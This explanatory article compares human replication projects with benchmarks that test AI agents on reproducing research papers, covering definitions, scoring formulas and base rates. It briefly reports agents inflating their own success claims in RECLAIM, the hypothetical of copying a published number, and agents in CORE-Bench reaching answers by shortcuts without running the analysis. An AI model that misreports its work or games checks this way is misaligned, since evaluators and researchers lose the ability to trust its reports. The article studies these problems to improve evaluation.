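# What large replication projects teach about grading AI systems on reproducing research

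## What does it mean to reproduce a paper, and how is an AI agent tested on it?

Reproducing a published study means trying to obtain its results again. Scientists do this to learn which findings they can build on, and over the past decade or so several large projects have done it for dozens or hundreds of papers at a time. More recently, AI developers have started using it as a test. They give a paper to an AI agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, and grade how much of the paper it reproduces. In the human projects, skilled people with time and money also failed to reproduce many papers, which complicates the common view that a high score is a sign the agent could do research of its own.

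### Four kinds of attempt

The word "reproduce" can cover a lot, even for one small result from machine learning. In 2025 Yang and colleagues presented SharpZO, a method for adapting a model of images and text to a new task without the backward pass through the network that ordinary training needs. They reported an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, after training on sixteen labelled examples per class. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) picked that number for *RECLAIM*, a benchmark of 100 reproduction tasks for AI agents. The number is a claim, meaning one specific finding that somebody can check, and a paper usually has several.

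In a *same-data reproduction*, someone repeats the paper's analysis on its own data, with or without the original code, and checks whether the result is again 79.42%. If the code is missing, or a test's organisers withhold it, the person has to rebuild the method from its description, and the attempt is a *reimplementation*. A *reanalysis* keeps the claim and the EuroSAT images but makes a different defensible choice in the analysis, such as averaging over many random draws of the sixteen examples. A *replication* tests the claim on new data. For example, a team might label fresh satellite images and check whether SharpZO still outperforms its rivals on them, without expecting exactly 79.42%. "Reproduction" on its own covers all of these.

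Reimplementation deserves its own name because it also tests the paper's text. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues that a paper is supposed to record what its authors learned, so if nobody can get the result without their code, the text may have left out something essential. The code may also contain a bug that improves the result. Rerunning the code would repeat the bug, but reimplementing the method from the paper's description might expose it.

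Research communities use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in conflicting ways, as the glossary entry in NNLM's *Reproducibility* warns. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses "replicate" for reimplementation, in which an agent rebuilds a paper's experiments from scratch and may not look at the authors' code. Chris Drummond, cited in The Gradient, used "replicability" for nearly the opposite, running the authors' own code. The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that has led much of the replication work done by people, acknowledges in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that some of its "Reproducibility projects" collected new data. It now uses "reproducibility" for the same analysis of the same data, "robustness" for a different analysis of the same data, "replicability" for work with new data, and "repeatability"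 for all three.

A success rate means little without knowing which kind of check produced it, because a paper can pass one kind and fail another. The Center for Open Science reports that in the largest human project, the three measures of repeatability were only modestly correlated.

### The human projects

Most of the large projects run by human researchers were replications. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) repeated 100 studies from three journals with new participants, using the original materials where they were available. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington, Mathur and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers.

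The Many Labs studies tested a few psychological findings, each on many groups of participants, to see whether results varied with the setting. The first, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 effects on 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. *Many Labs 2*, by Klein, Vianello and colleagues, tested 28 findings on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories.

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is the largest of these efforts and the most useful for comparison with AI. It began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and its 865 researchers reported their main results in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), they sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and tested subsets by same-data reproduction,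 reanalysis and replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers the replications of 274 claims. Colleagues reviewed the replication plans in advance, and the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Only about half of the claims held up, so small samples cannot explain most of the failures.

### One AI test from start to finish

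The SharpZO task shows how such a test works. Before any agent starts, Salunkhe and colleagues find the experiment in the paper that takes the fewest resources to run and still supports the central claim. They write down its metric, the published value and the threshold a new result must meet. The tolerance is how far a new result may be from the published one and still count as a reproduction. It determines whether a run that measures 78.9% has reproduced a published 79.42%.

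They also check whether the authors released the code, the data and the trained model weights. If all three are public, the agent can run the code or evaluate the trained model. It has to train the model first if the weights are missing, and write the method itself if the code is missing.

The agent then receives the source text of the paper, any supplement, links to the artifacts and the target. It has to work out the exact settings behind the target from the paper. It also has to install the software, resolve version conflicts, debug and decide which experiments to run. It has a fixed allowance of computing time, measured in hours on an H100 (a data-centre graphics chip), and no target in the set is estimated to need more than 96 of these hours. A log records its commands, outputs and saved files. At the end, the agent writes a report on what it ran, what it measured and whether it thinks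 the result reproduced.

A judge, which can be a person or a language model, grades the attempt using a rubric, a written list of criteria. Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model and fixed the rubric before grading began. Their judge treats the statements in the agent's report as unproven, traces each number back to the run that produced it, and recomputes figures from the saved files where the log leaves doubt. It never reruns the whole experiment. The attempt gets a mark from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as reproduced. An agent that copied 79.42% from the paper gets zero. If the judge missed the copying, the attempt would be a false success, meaning it was graded as a reproduction although the agent did not obtain the result.

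The agents' own reports would have been a poor substitute for the judge's grading. Across 400 pairings of agent and paper, the agents declared success 128 times and the judge confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 declared 43 successes where the judge found 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, declaring 19 where the judge found 27.

Other tests rearrange these parts. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, the agent must write all the code itself and leave a script that regenerates the results. The organisers run that script on a fresh machine, so that they can tell its output apart from numbers the agent typed in by hand. Starace and colleagues wrote the rubrics together with an author of each of the 20 papers. Each rubric is a tree. At the tips are 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in all, and every branch above them takes the weighted average of the scores below it:

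score of a branch = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each s is the score of one item under the branch and each w is its weight. Some requirements concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the result matches the paper. Suppose a branch holds one of each, with weights 1, 1 and 2. An agent whose code is right and runs, but whose result does not match, scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%. A PaperBench score of 50% therefore does not mean that the agent reproduced half the results, and it may have matched none of them. RECLAIM's reproduction rate counts only papers whose target the agent actually reached, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

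A test can also grade each claim in a paper separately. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face's open challenge *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to have their agents reproduce papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Agents had to keep a public logbook with a page for each major claim. Hugging Face told agents to record how the scale of their runs compared with the paper's, and to label a scaled-down experiment "toy" rather than present it as a full reproduction. An automated judge then checked the logbooks. Such tests are no longer limited to machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has 93 tasks in 12 research areas.

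### Why the scores matter

Reproducing papers serves as a proxy for the ability to do AI research. Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as a measure for the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to watch for dangerous levels of ability, including the ability to do AI research without people. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, gives a reason to accept this proxy. Papers leave out details, so whoever rebuilds one has to guess at the missing pieces and test those guesses, much as in open-ended research. The argument is plausible for reimplementation but much weaker for rerunning code that already works. Even in a reimplementation, someone else has already chosen the question and found an answer.

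The scores have a second use, because agents have begun to check published research. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model over the code and data behind 4,452 economics articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, more than three quarters. A flag could reflect a wrong headline result, a slip in an appendix table or a mistake by the model, and anyone acting on the flags needs to know how often each occurs.

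Research done by agents also needs checking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution records, which an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

### Four outcomes behind one score

An agent's attempt to reproduce a claim has four possible outcomes, depending on whether competent people can reproduce the claim at all and whether the agent obtained the result.

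| | Competent people can reproduce the claim | Competent people cannot reproduce the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent obtains the result** | Real success | Suspect match: a lucky random seed, a bug shared with the authors, or a success where people failed |
| **The agent does not obtain the result** | Agent failure | Paper failure, whether the agent worked well or badly |

The usual score adds up the top row and ignores the columns. Let b be the base rate, the share of claims in the test that competent people can reproduce. Let p be the agent's success rate on those claims, and q its rate of suspect matches on the rest. Then, if the judge makes no mistakes,

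score = b × p + (1 − b) × q

Very different agents can get the same score. Suppose an agent reproduces 40 of 100 claims, for a score of 40%. If people can reproduce 80 of the claims, including those 40, the agent has failed on 40 that were within reach, and the other 20 misses are due to the papers. If people can reproduce only 50, the same score reflects 10 agent failures and 50 paper failures. The agent obtained 50% of the reproducible results in the first case and 80% in the second. Suspect matches can also inflate the score, since 30 real successes and 10 lucky ones also make 40%. A careless judge adds false successes, and a rubric with partial credit can give an agent marks for code aimed at a result that nobody could obtain.

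People misread the bottom row by blaming either the paper or the agent for the other's mistake. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports the assessment of Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist who looked at some of them. The first on the list concerned a paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time. Torrey thought the paper's statement that simulations match observations was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. The model was auditing papers rather than rerunning them, but the confusion is the same, because its mistake was attributed to the paper. A benchmark that blames the agent for every failure makes the reverse mistake whenever a paper is at fault.

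An agent's log cannot establish whether a paper's claim is reproducible. Salunkhe and colleagues had 76 runs in which the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Without human reproductions on the same machines, they could not distinguish agent error from ordinary variation between random seeds and hardware. They note that separating agents' errors from errors in the papers would take an exhaustive human effort. Including some calibration papers, whose reproducibility skilled people have already established, takes less work. If people obtained a result with the same materials and the agent repeatedly does not, the agent is probably at fault. If the judge reports a match where people found none, someone should inspect both the run and the judge. For all the other papers in a test, evaluators have to estimate the base rate of reproducibility from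 the results of human attempts to reproduce papers.

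## How often do skilled people fail to reproduce published results?

Researchers who collect new data to test a published finding fail to confirm it about half the time. Those who repeat a paper's own analysis on the same data fail on about a quarter of the papers they can test. In machine learning, the few existing studies report failure rates between a third and three quarters of papers. These rates give the best available estimates of b, the share of claims that competent people can reproduce. Each estimate depends on which papers the project started with, how many attempts it finished and how it defined success.

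### Replications with new data

The 2015 psychology project took its papers from the 2008 issues of three journals. The organisers made 158 articles available, volunteer teams took on 111 of them, and 100 replications were ready by the deadline. The main criterion was statistical significance, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Of the 97 original results that were significant, 35 (36%) were significant again in the same direction. The average effect was about half its original size.

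Camerer and colleagues used the same criterion and found higher replication rates in two smaller projects. For *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), they repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals, and the results of 11 (61%) replicated. In 2018 they repeated 21 social science experiments that *Nature* and *Science* had published between 2010 and 2015, and the results of 13 (62%) replicated. In samples this small, one experiment changes the rate by about five percentage points.

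Errington and colleagues finished only 50 of the 193 cancer experiments they had planned. They applied five yes-or-no criteria to 112 effects and counted an effect as replicated if it met at least three. By that count, 51 (46%) replicated. The rate was 40% where the original paper had reported an effect and 80% where it had reported none, though there were only 15 results of the second kind. The other projects described here selected almost only positive results, so their rates apply to claims that something works or makes a difference.

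The lowest replication rate comes from sports science. Murphy, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, selected experiments with a significant main effect published in leading journals from 2016 to 2021. They matched studies to volunteer laboratories with suitable equipment and expertise, and asked the laboratories to decline a study only if it was not feasible. Of the 25 replications they analysed, 7 (28%) succeeded, whereas they had expected about 61% based on an earlier estimate for the field. They counted a replication as successful only if its effect was significant, in the same direction as the original, and not significantly smaller than the original. This test was stricter than the one used in psychology, which may explain part of the shortfall.

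SCORE started from a random sample of 1,500 eligible papers published between 2009 and 2018, each with a positive claim that rested on a statistical test. Teams began replications for 198 of these papers and completed them for 164. The selection depended on feasibility, money and the interests of the available researchers, so the completed set is not a random sample. Psychology, for example, made up a quarter of the eligible papers but more than a third of the completed ones.

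*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports its results both by claim and by paper. Of 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) were significant again with the same pattern. Most papers contributed one claim but some contributed several, so the project also weighted each paper equally, which lowered the rate to 49.3%. With that weighting, 40.4% of the replications found no significant effect and 9.7% found a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The same choice arises in AI tests. Hugging Face's challenge had a page for each major claim, while RECLAIM uses one target per paper, so their scores would differ even with identical agents and papers.

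Effects also shrank. SCORE expressed most of them as a correlation, r, which is 0 if two quantities are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. The median fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by the other, so a typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the variation to about 1%. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because a project that selects only significant results will pick up some that were significant because chance had inflated them, and these tend to come out smaller the second time. A machine learning paper that reports the best of several training runs creates the same problem for anyone trying to match its result.

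The rates for the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education contributed only 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Rates for the three disciplines with more than 20 completed papers ranged from 42.5% to 49%. The choice of criterion mattered far more, since SCORE's 13 criteria gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

In 66 of the papers SCORE tried to replicate, teams tested the claim on existing data that the original authors had not used, such as another survey. The success rate for these papers was 51.4%, compared with 47.8% for the 98 papers where teams collected new data. An agent can download a second dataset much more easily than it can run an experiment on human participants, so designers of an AI test could copy this part of SCORE's replication work most directly.

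### The same analysis on the same data

New participants and new settings can change a result even if the original was sound. A same-data reproduction removes that explanation.

SCORE also tested whether published results could be reproduced. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) began with a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals. Authors had shared data for 144 papers (24%), and the project could rebuild the datasets for another 38 from underlying sources such as census records. Analysts assessed 143 of these 182 papers, covering 551 claims.

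A claim counted as precisely reproducible if every statistic matched the published one, and as approximately reproducible if effects were within 15% of the published values and p-values within 0.05 of them. With each paper weighted equally, 53.6% of the 143 papers reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately.

The 73.5% represents 105 papers, which are 17.5% of the original 600. The 17.5% measures what share of published results an outsider could verify with the effort the project made. The 73.5% is a better guide to how often papers report their own analyses accurately, although nobody knows how the papers without data would have fared. If all 457 untested papers had reproduced, the rate for the whole sample would be 94%. An AI test that includes only papers with accessible data leaves out the papers that account for the gap between 17.5% and 73.5%.

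Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, examined 560 papers on how people and animals learn from one another. They could recover the data for 30%. They estimated that, with usable data and a clear description of the analysis, results would match the published ones 96% of the time. The overall chance of recovering the data and reproducing the result was 23%.

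Among the papers that SCORE's analysts could test, success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. The Center for Open Science reports that when analysts had both data and code, the rate of approximate reproduction was 91% and the rate of precise reproduction was 77%. When they had to rebuild the dataset, the rates were 38% and 11%. The accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues gives rates of 73% and 43% for papers with data but no code, where analysts wrote their own code from the description. Those rates come from only about 22 papers, and the manuscript's counts differ slightly from the published ones.

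Authors who share their code may also be more careful, which could explain part of why their results reproduce more often. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 85 teams to reproduce the same published study on immigration and policy preferences with or without its code. With the code, 76.9% of the results matched the original to the second decimal place, compared with 48.1% without it. The gap is close to the one in SCORE, so the code does seem to make much of the difference. The gap was smaller when results had to match the original only in the effect's sign and whether it was statistically significant, with 95.7% agreeing with the code and 89.3% without.

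The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to check published work, found a higher reproduction rate in newer papers. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 articles published in 12 journals in 2022 or 2023. The journals require authors to share data and code, and most employ an editor who checks that the results reproduce before publication. The institute's teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. In the other cases, some of the code or data was missing, the code failed to run, or it produced inconsistent results. Missing software packages and broken file paths did not count as failures, because the teams fixed them.

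Most of the institute's teams chose their paper, usually from a shortlist of about five, and the sample favours studies with public data. The institute describes the rate as a possible "optimistic upper bound". Earlier checks support this. Breznau and colleagues cite a check of 168 finance studies that reproduced only 52% of the numerical results. They also cite a check of 35 papers from the journal *Cognition*, in which 37% of the papers had at least one number that the checkers could not get within 10% of the original, even with the authors' help.

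A reproducible result can still be wrong. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, an earlier version of the institute's study by Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, reported coding errors in about 25% of the papers, excluding trivial ones such as missing packages. The institute's teams also reanalysed the data with different but reasonable choices, and 72% of the significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. Teams with more coding experience found less robust results, perhaps because they were better at spotting weaknesses.

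A discipline's replication rate can be a poor guide to how often its results reproduce. Economics had the lowest replication rate of SCORE's six disciplines, but Miske and colleagues report in their manuscript that 67% of the economics papers they tested reproduced precisely. That is about the same as in political science and well above the 38% for the other four disciplines combined.

### Machine learning papers

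There is much less evidence for machine learning, the field that most AI tests draw on. In the largest study, one person, Edward Raff, tried to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without using the authors' code. He reported in 2019 that he had succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%). He counted a paper as reproduced if his implementation supported about three quarters of its claims.

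Raff chose papers that were relevant to a software library of machine learning methods. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues say in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* that this probably raised his reproduction rate, because the sample leans towards statistical methods and each implementation makes the next one easier. Someone who has already built dozens of related algorithms is more likely to succeed with a new one than a competent newcomer.

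Gundersen and colleagues took a broader sample, the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped 8 of the 30 at the outset because they could not get the data or the special hardware. One of these was the paper on AlphaGo, the Go-playing system. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22 and did not contact the authors.

Of the 7 papers with both code and data, 5 were reproduced and 1 was partly reproduced. Of the 15 with data only, 1 was reproduced and 4 were partly reproduced. In total, 11 of the 22 papers (50%) were at least partly reproduced. A result could pass with different numbers as long as it led to the same conclusion.

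The 50% success rate is a poor measure of how much of each paper the team reproduced. Most papers contained several experiments, and the team often ran out of time or found that some of the code was missing. It then judged the paper on the experiments it had finished. One paper counted as a success because of a single experiment out of ten, and XGBoost, a very widely used prediction method, because of two out of four. The team completed every experiment in only three papers, and only one of these, which had a single experiment, matched throughout. The success rate for the same 22 papers is therefore 50% if partial successes count, 27% if every finished experiment has to match, and 5% if the team also has to finish every experiment. An AI benchmark that scored each paper by the share of its experiments that matched would give the same human work about 20%.

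The team also recorded what went wrong in each attempt. Poorly documented code did not seem to matter much if the authors had shared it, but poorly documented data did. The attempt failed in all five cases where the dataset online differed from the one the paper specified, and in all four where the paper did not explain how the authors had divided the data for training and testing. With 20 types of problem and only 22 papers, these patterns are suggestive at best.

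Researchers sometimes fail to reproduce results even when they have the code and data. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Arvan, Pina and Parde, who used open code and data to try to reproduce eight papers on language processing and succeeded with two (25%). They also cite two older studies with similar methods, one of them in computer systems research, that found rates of 26% and 32%. Gundersen's team at least partly reproduced six of seven papers with code. Samples of seven and eight papers are too small to show which outcome is typical.

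The field's own reproducibility challenge has invited people to reproduce conference papers for years, but it cannot supply a base rate because participants pick their own papers and the collection includes only accepted reports. Most participants in 2022 were students doing it as part of a course. Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023), in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*, report that the organisers received 74 reports and accepted 45 after peer review, but they do not report how many of the papers reproduced. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) accepted 16 papers. Individual reports might still help to identify calibration papers.

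### Why none of these rates is a ceiling for an agent

None of these figures can be taken as the highest score that a faultless agent could reach. Suppose an agent has to reimplement machine learning papers without their code and reproduces 50% of them. If Raff's 63.5% is the ceiling, the agent reproduced almost four fifths of what was possible. If the ceiling is the 33% that Gundersen and colleagues managed from data alone, the agent scored well above it, which should be impossible. The two studies used different papers, criteria and time limits, and a new benchmark will differ from both.

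Using a rate from the wrong kind of reproduction makes the error larger. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* reviewed 177 studies from many fields that other researchers had tried to reproduce. Those researchers judged 53.7% of the attempts successful. Among the 35 attempts that only reanalyzed existing data, the rate was 88.6%. SCORE's 49% is therefore a poor standard for judging an agent that only has to rerun code, because many findings that fail with new participants come from papers whose numbers are accurate.

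Human rates also include the replicators' own mistakes. Breznau and colleagues' 85 teams all had the same study in front of them, so the differences between teams cannot be the paper's fault, and the researchers did trace many of the errors to mistakes and differences in procedure. If people succeed on a share s of the claims that are truly reproducible, and get no lucky matches on the others, their success rate h will be

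h = b × s, and so b = h / s

SCORE's rate was about 73% for papers with data but no code. Breznau's teams without code agreed with the original on 89% of results. If s were also 89%, the base rate would be 82% rather than 73%. This is only a rough illustration, since the two projects used different criteria and Breznau's figure comes from a single study. SCORE also made some allowance for teams' mistakes. Where more than one team had tried to reproduce the same claim, Miske and colleagues combined the outcomes under the most generous rules possible. A benchmark that gives the agent one attempt per paper has no such allowance.

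Time limits have a similar effect. For 12 of the 22 papers they tried to reproduce, Gundersen and colleagues spent the full 40 hours without completing all the experiments. Some of those experiments might have worked with another week, and an agent that can write code quickly and run many jobs in parallel may finish them. An agent's success is therefore less suspicious where people ran out of time than where they completed the experiment and got a different answer. Agents have limits too, and a test that allows too little computing time will prevent them from reproducing results that a person reproduced with more.

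Leaving out papers that were never attempted probably biases the success rate in the opposite direction. The rate would drop from 50% to 37% if all eight papers that Gundersen and colleagues set aside had failed, and rise to 63% if all eight had succeeded. Papers that need rare hardware or restricted data are probably harder than average to reproduce, so the lower end seems more likely for the full set. Benchmark organisers who leave out expensive papers should expect a higher base rate than in a random sample, and they should report how many they left out.

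Most of the evidence is also old. SCORE's papers stop at 2018, Raff's at 2017 and Gundersen's at 2016, whereas AI benchmarks often use papers from the past year or two. Authors share more than they used to. According to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, the share of journals in SCORE's same-data sample that require authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025. More sharing may raise the reproduction rate for new papers, but perhaps only because more of them can be tested. In Miske and colleagues' manuscript, newer papers were more likely to come with data, but among the papers analysts tested, newer ones did not reproduce noticeably more often.

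Finally, an average does not identify which papers will fail. With a base rate of 74%, a benchmark of 100 papers contains about 26 that skilled people could not reproduce. For replications, even testing a paper directly may not identify it as a failure. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) simulated studies with features like SCORE's and found that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information for a definite verdict. A paper used to calibrate a replication test should therefore have several human replications. For a test on the same data, two or three independent analysts getting the same number would be stronger evidence that a paper is reproducible than any published average.

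### Which rate for which test

With those cautions, evaluators can still take a sensible starting range from the human results. The right range depends mainly on what the agent receives and what it has to do.

| What the AI test asks for | Human success rates that bear on it | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun an analysis or experiment with the authors' code and data, as in RECLAIM tasks with public artifacts | Social sciences: 91% approximate, 77% precise (Miske and colleagues). Economics and political science: 85% (Institute for Replication). Machine learning: 6 of 7 at least partly (Gundersen and colleagues), 2 of 8 (Arvan and colleagues) | The machine learning samples are tiny, and the 85% comes from journals with strict sharing rules |
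| Write the code from the paper's description, as in PaperBench | Machine learning: 63.5% (Raff), 5 of 15 at least partly (Gundersen and colleagues). Social sciences: 73% approximate, 43% precise (Miske and colleagues) | The rates depend on the replicator's experience and time limit |
| Rebuild the dataset from its sources and write the code | Social sciences: 38% approximate, 11% precise (Miske and colleagues) | The rates come from about 40 papers, and many failures may be due to missing detail in the text |
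| Test the claim on the same data with a different reasonable analysis | Economics and political science: 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction (Institute for Replication) | More experienced teams found lower rates |
| Test the claim on new data | Social sciences: 49% of papers, 55% of claims (SCORE). Psychology: 36%. Experimental economics: 61%. *Nature* and *Science* experiments: 62%. Cancer biology: 46% of effects. Sports science: 28% (Murphy and colleagues) | The criteria differ, and none of these projects tested machine learning papers |

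## What do agents score, and how much does the choice of papers decide it?

The best published scores on four prominent reproduction tests range from 14% to 100%. The tests differ in which papers the organisers chose, what they gave the agent and what they counted as success. Stronger agents do not explain the range, because the model that scored 14% is newer than the one that scored 100%.

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether agents can rerun authors' published code. It is the fourth test discussed here, after PaperBench, RECLAIM and PaperBenchX.

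| Test | What the agent receives | Choice of papers | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (hardest level) | Code, data and a README file | Papers whose code the organisers had confirmed to work | 78% of tasks on the original version, 100% on the 2026 version |
| PaperBench | The paper and clarifications from its authors, but no code | 20 prominent ICML 2024 papers that passed filters for feasibility and detail | 21% of rubric credit in the main 2025 experiment |
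| RECLAIM | The paper and whatever its authors released | 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, split about equally by what the authors released | 27% of papers |
| PaperBenchX | The paper, a task description and working scientific software | 93 papers in 12 research areas, each with a workflow that an expert had run | 59% of rubric credit, 14% of tasks in full |

### Rerunning code that works

CORE-Bench tasks come from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish code packaged with the data and software it needs. The agent has to run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy or which group has the highest median in a graph. At the hardest level it gets no instructions for installing the software or running the analysis. The original test has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Siegel and colleagues kept only papers they had confirmed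 to be reproducible on a local machine and, as Salunkhe and colleagues point out, saw no need to include an irreproducible one.

Scores on the hardest level of CORE-Bench rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, according to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The maintainers' leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the 78% under Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The same model had scored at most 42% in other scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. When the maintainers corrected grading errors by hand, the 78% rose to 95.5%, and they declared the benchmark solved.

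Once agents were this capable, the maintainers could see what was wrong with the test. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, went through the agents' logs and found problems in 31 of the 45 tasks. Fifteen tasks contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts, with four tasks in both groups. In one task, an agent could guess the label of the blue line in a plot from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. In another, it could find the answer by counting rows in a data file, without running the analysis. Earlier agents had often got stuck installing software, so they rarely reached the point where these flaws mattered.

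Some of the errors show how hard it is to guarantee that a paper reproduces. Four tasks were unsolvable because data or software had disappeared or the results changed from run to run. Nadgir and colleagues describe one task where three trial runs had all given the same answer. Several agents then gave different answers without any visible mistake, so the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the result varied.

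CORE-Bench v1.1 has 39 tasks. It drops 16 tasks from the earlier version, edits 15 and adds 10. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 got all 39 right in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, and several versions of OpenAI's agents got 38. Scores still depended heavily on the scaffold. With the same papers and reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 95% in OpenAI's own Codex tool and 51% in CORE-Agent.

Nadgir and colleagues also built an out-of-distribution set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, to test whether agents do as well in other fields. Twelve agent configurations scored between 84% and 100%, but each task is worth more than five points, so the differences between them mean little. The high scores show that agents can also succeed in other disciplines when the code works, but not how they handle papers whose code doesn't work. The last round of checking may also have raised the scores slightly,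 because it covered only tasks that agents had failed and removed five of them. Removing broken tasks is reasonable, but checking only failures misses any task that agents passed by a shortcut.

### Rebuilding experiments without the code

PaperBench withholds the authors' code, so it tests reimplementation. Starace and colleagues began with papers that ICML 2024 had selected for talks or spotlights. They removed papers that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4 or new data from human participants, as well as papers that gave too little detail to rebuild the experiments. They then contacted authors about 42 papers, stopping once the authors for 20 had agreed to help write the rubrics. These authors also clarified gaps in their papers, and the agent received the clarifications.

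All of this should make the papers easier to reimplement than a typical paper from the conference. But Starace and colleagues judged reproducibility mainly by reading, and they did not complete each reimplementation to see what score was possible. They would not expect even the papers' original code to earn full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

In the main experiment, in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of six models with 21.0% of the rubric credit, while OpenAI's o1 earned 13.2%. A different scaffold, which kept agents from stopping early, reversed the order of these two models, raising o1 to 24.4% and lowering Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 16.1%.

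For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a machine learning PhD or were working towards one. Three people attempted each of four papers. They were matched to papers they felt confident about and could use AI assistants. After a week, only the person with the best attempt on each paper continued. On three of the papers, these best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. An agent that scored 41% on those papers would have matched selected experts working on papers that suited them, even though 41% looks like a failing score.

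These scores are now history. The models are several generations old, and their results say little about what current agents can do.

### Papers as their authors left them

RECLAIM comes closest to the situation of a researcher who must work with whatever is available for a new paper. Salunkhe and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers they had collected. A language model read each paper, identified the central claim and checked whether the code, data and trained weights were accessible. Anything behind a paywall, sign-up form or permission request counted as unavailable. The model completed these checks for 687 papers. Excluding papers without experiments and those untestable because of missing artifacts left 620.

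The researchers drew a pool of 200 from these and audited it themselves, checking the evidence for every artifact. They excluded experiments over the limit of 96 H100-hours and papers that depended on paid model services. The final 100 papers fall into three tiers by what their authors released: *Run* (code, data and weights), *Retrain* (no weights) and *Reimplement* (no code).

Each of four agents attempted every paper once:

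| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10% |

The best rates in the three tiers were 41%, 27% and 15%, with the 15% coming from a different agent from the other two. Every agent did worst on papers without code. Trained weights seem to have helped less than one might expect, since only DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better in the Run tier than in the Retrain tier, and that difference could be due to chance.

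The tiers differ in how much computing their experiments need, as well as in what the authors released. In the Run tier, 27 of the 34 experiments needed no more than 8 H100-hours and none needed more than 32. In the Reimplement tier, 8 of the 33 needed more than 32. All four agents scored lower on experiments that needed more computing, and only 1 of 48 attempts in the most compute-intensive group succeeded. The agents used 6% of their computing allowance in that group, so a larger allowance would probably not have helped. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that experiments that need more computing are also more complex. Part of the gap between 41% and 12% may therefore come from harder experiments rather than missing code.

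RECLAIM's organisers could separate the two by hiding the code of some Run papers from some agents, as Breznau and colleagues did with human teams. The difference in scores on those papers between agents with and without the code would measure how much the code helps.

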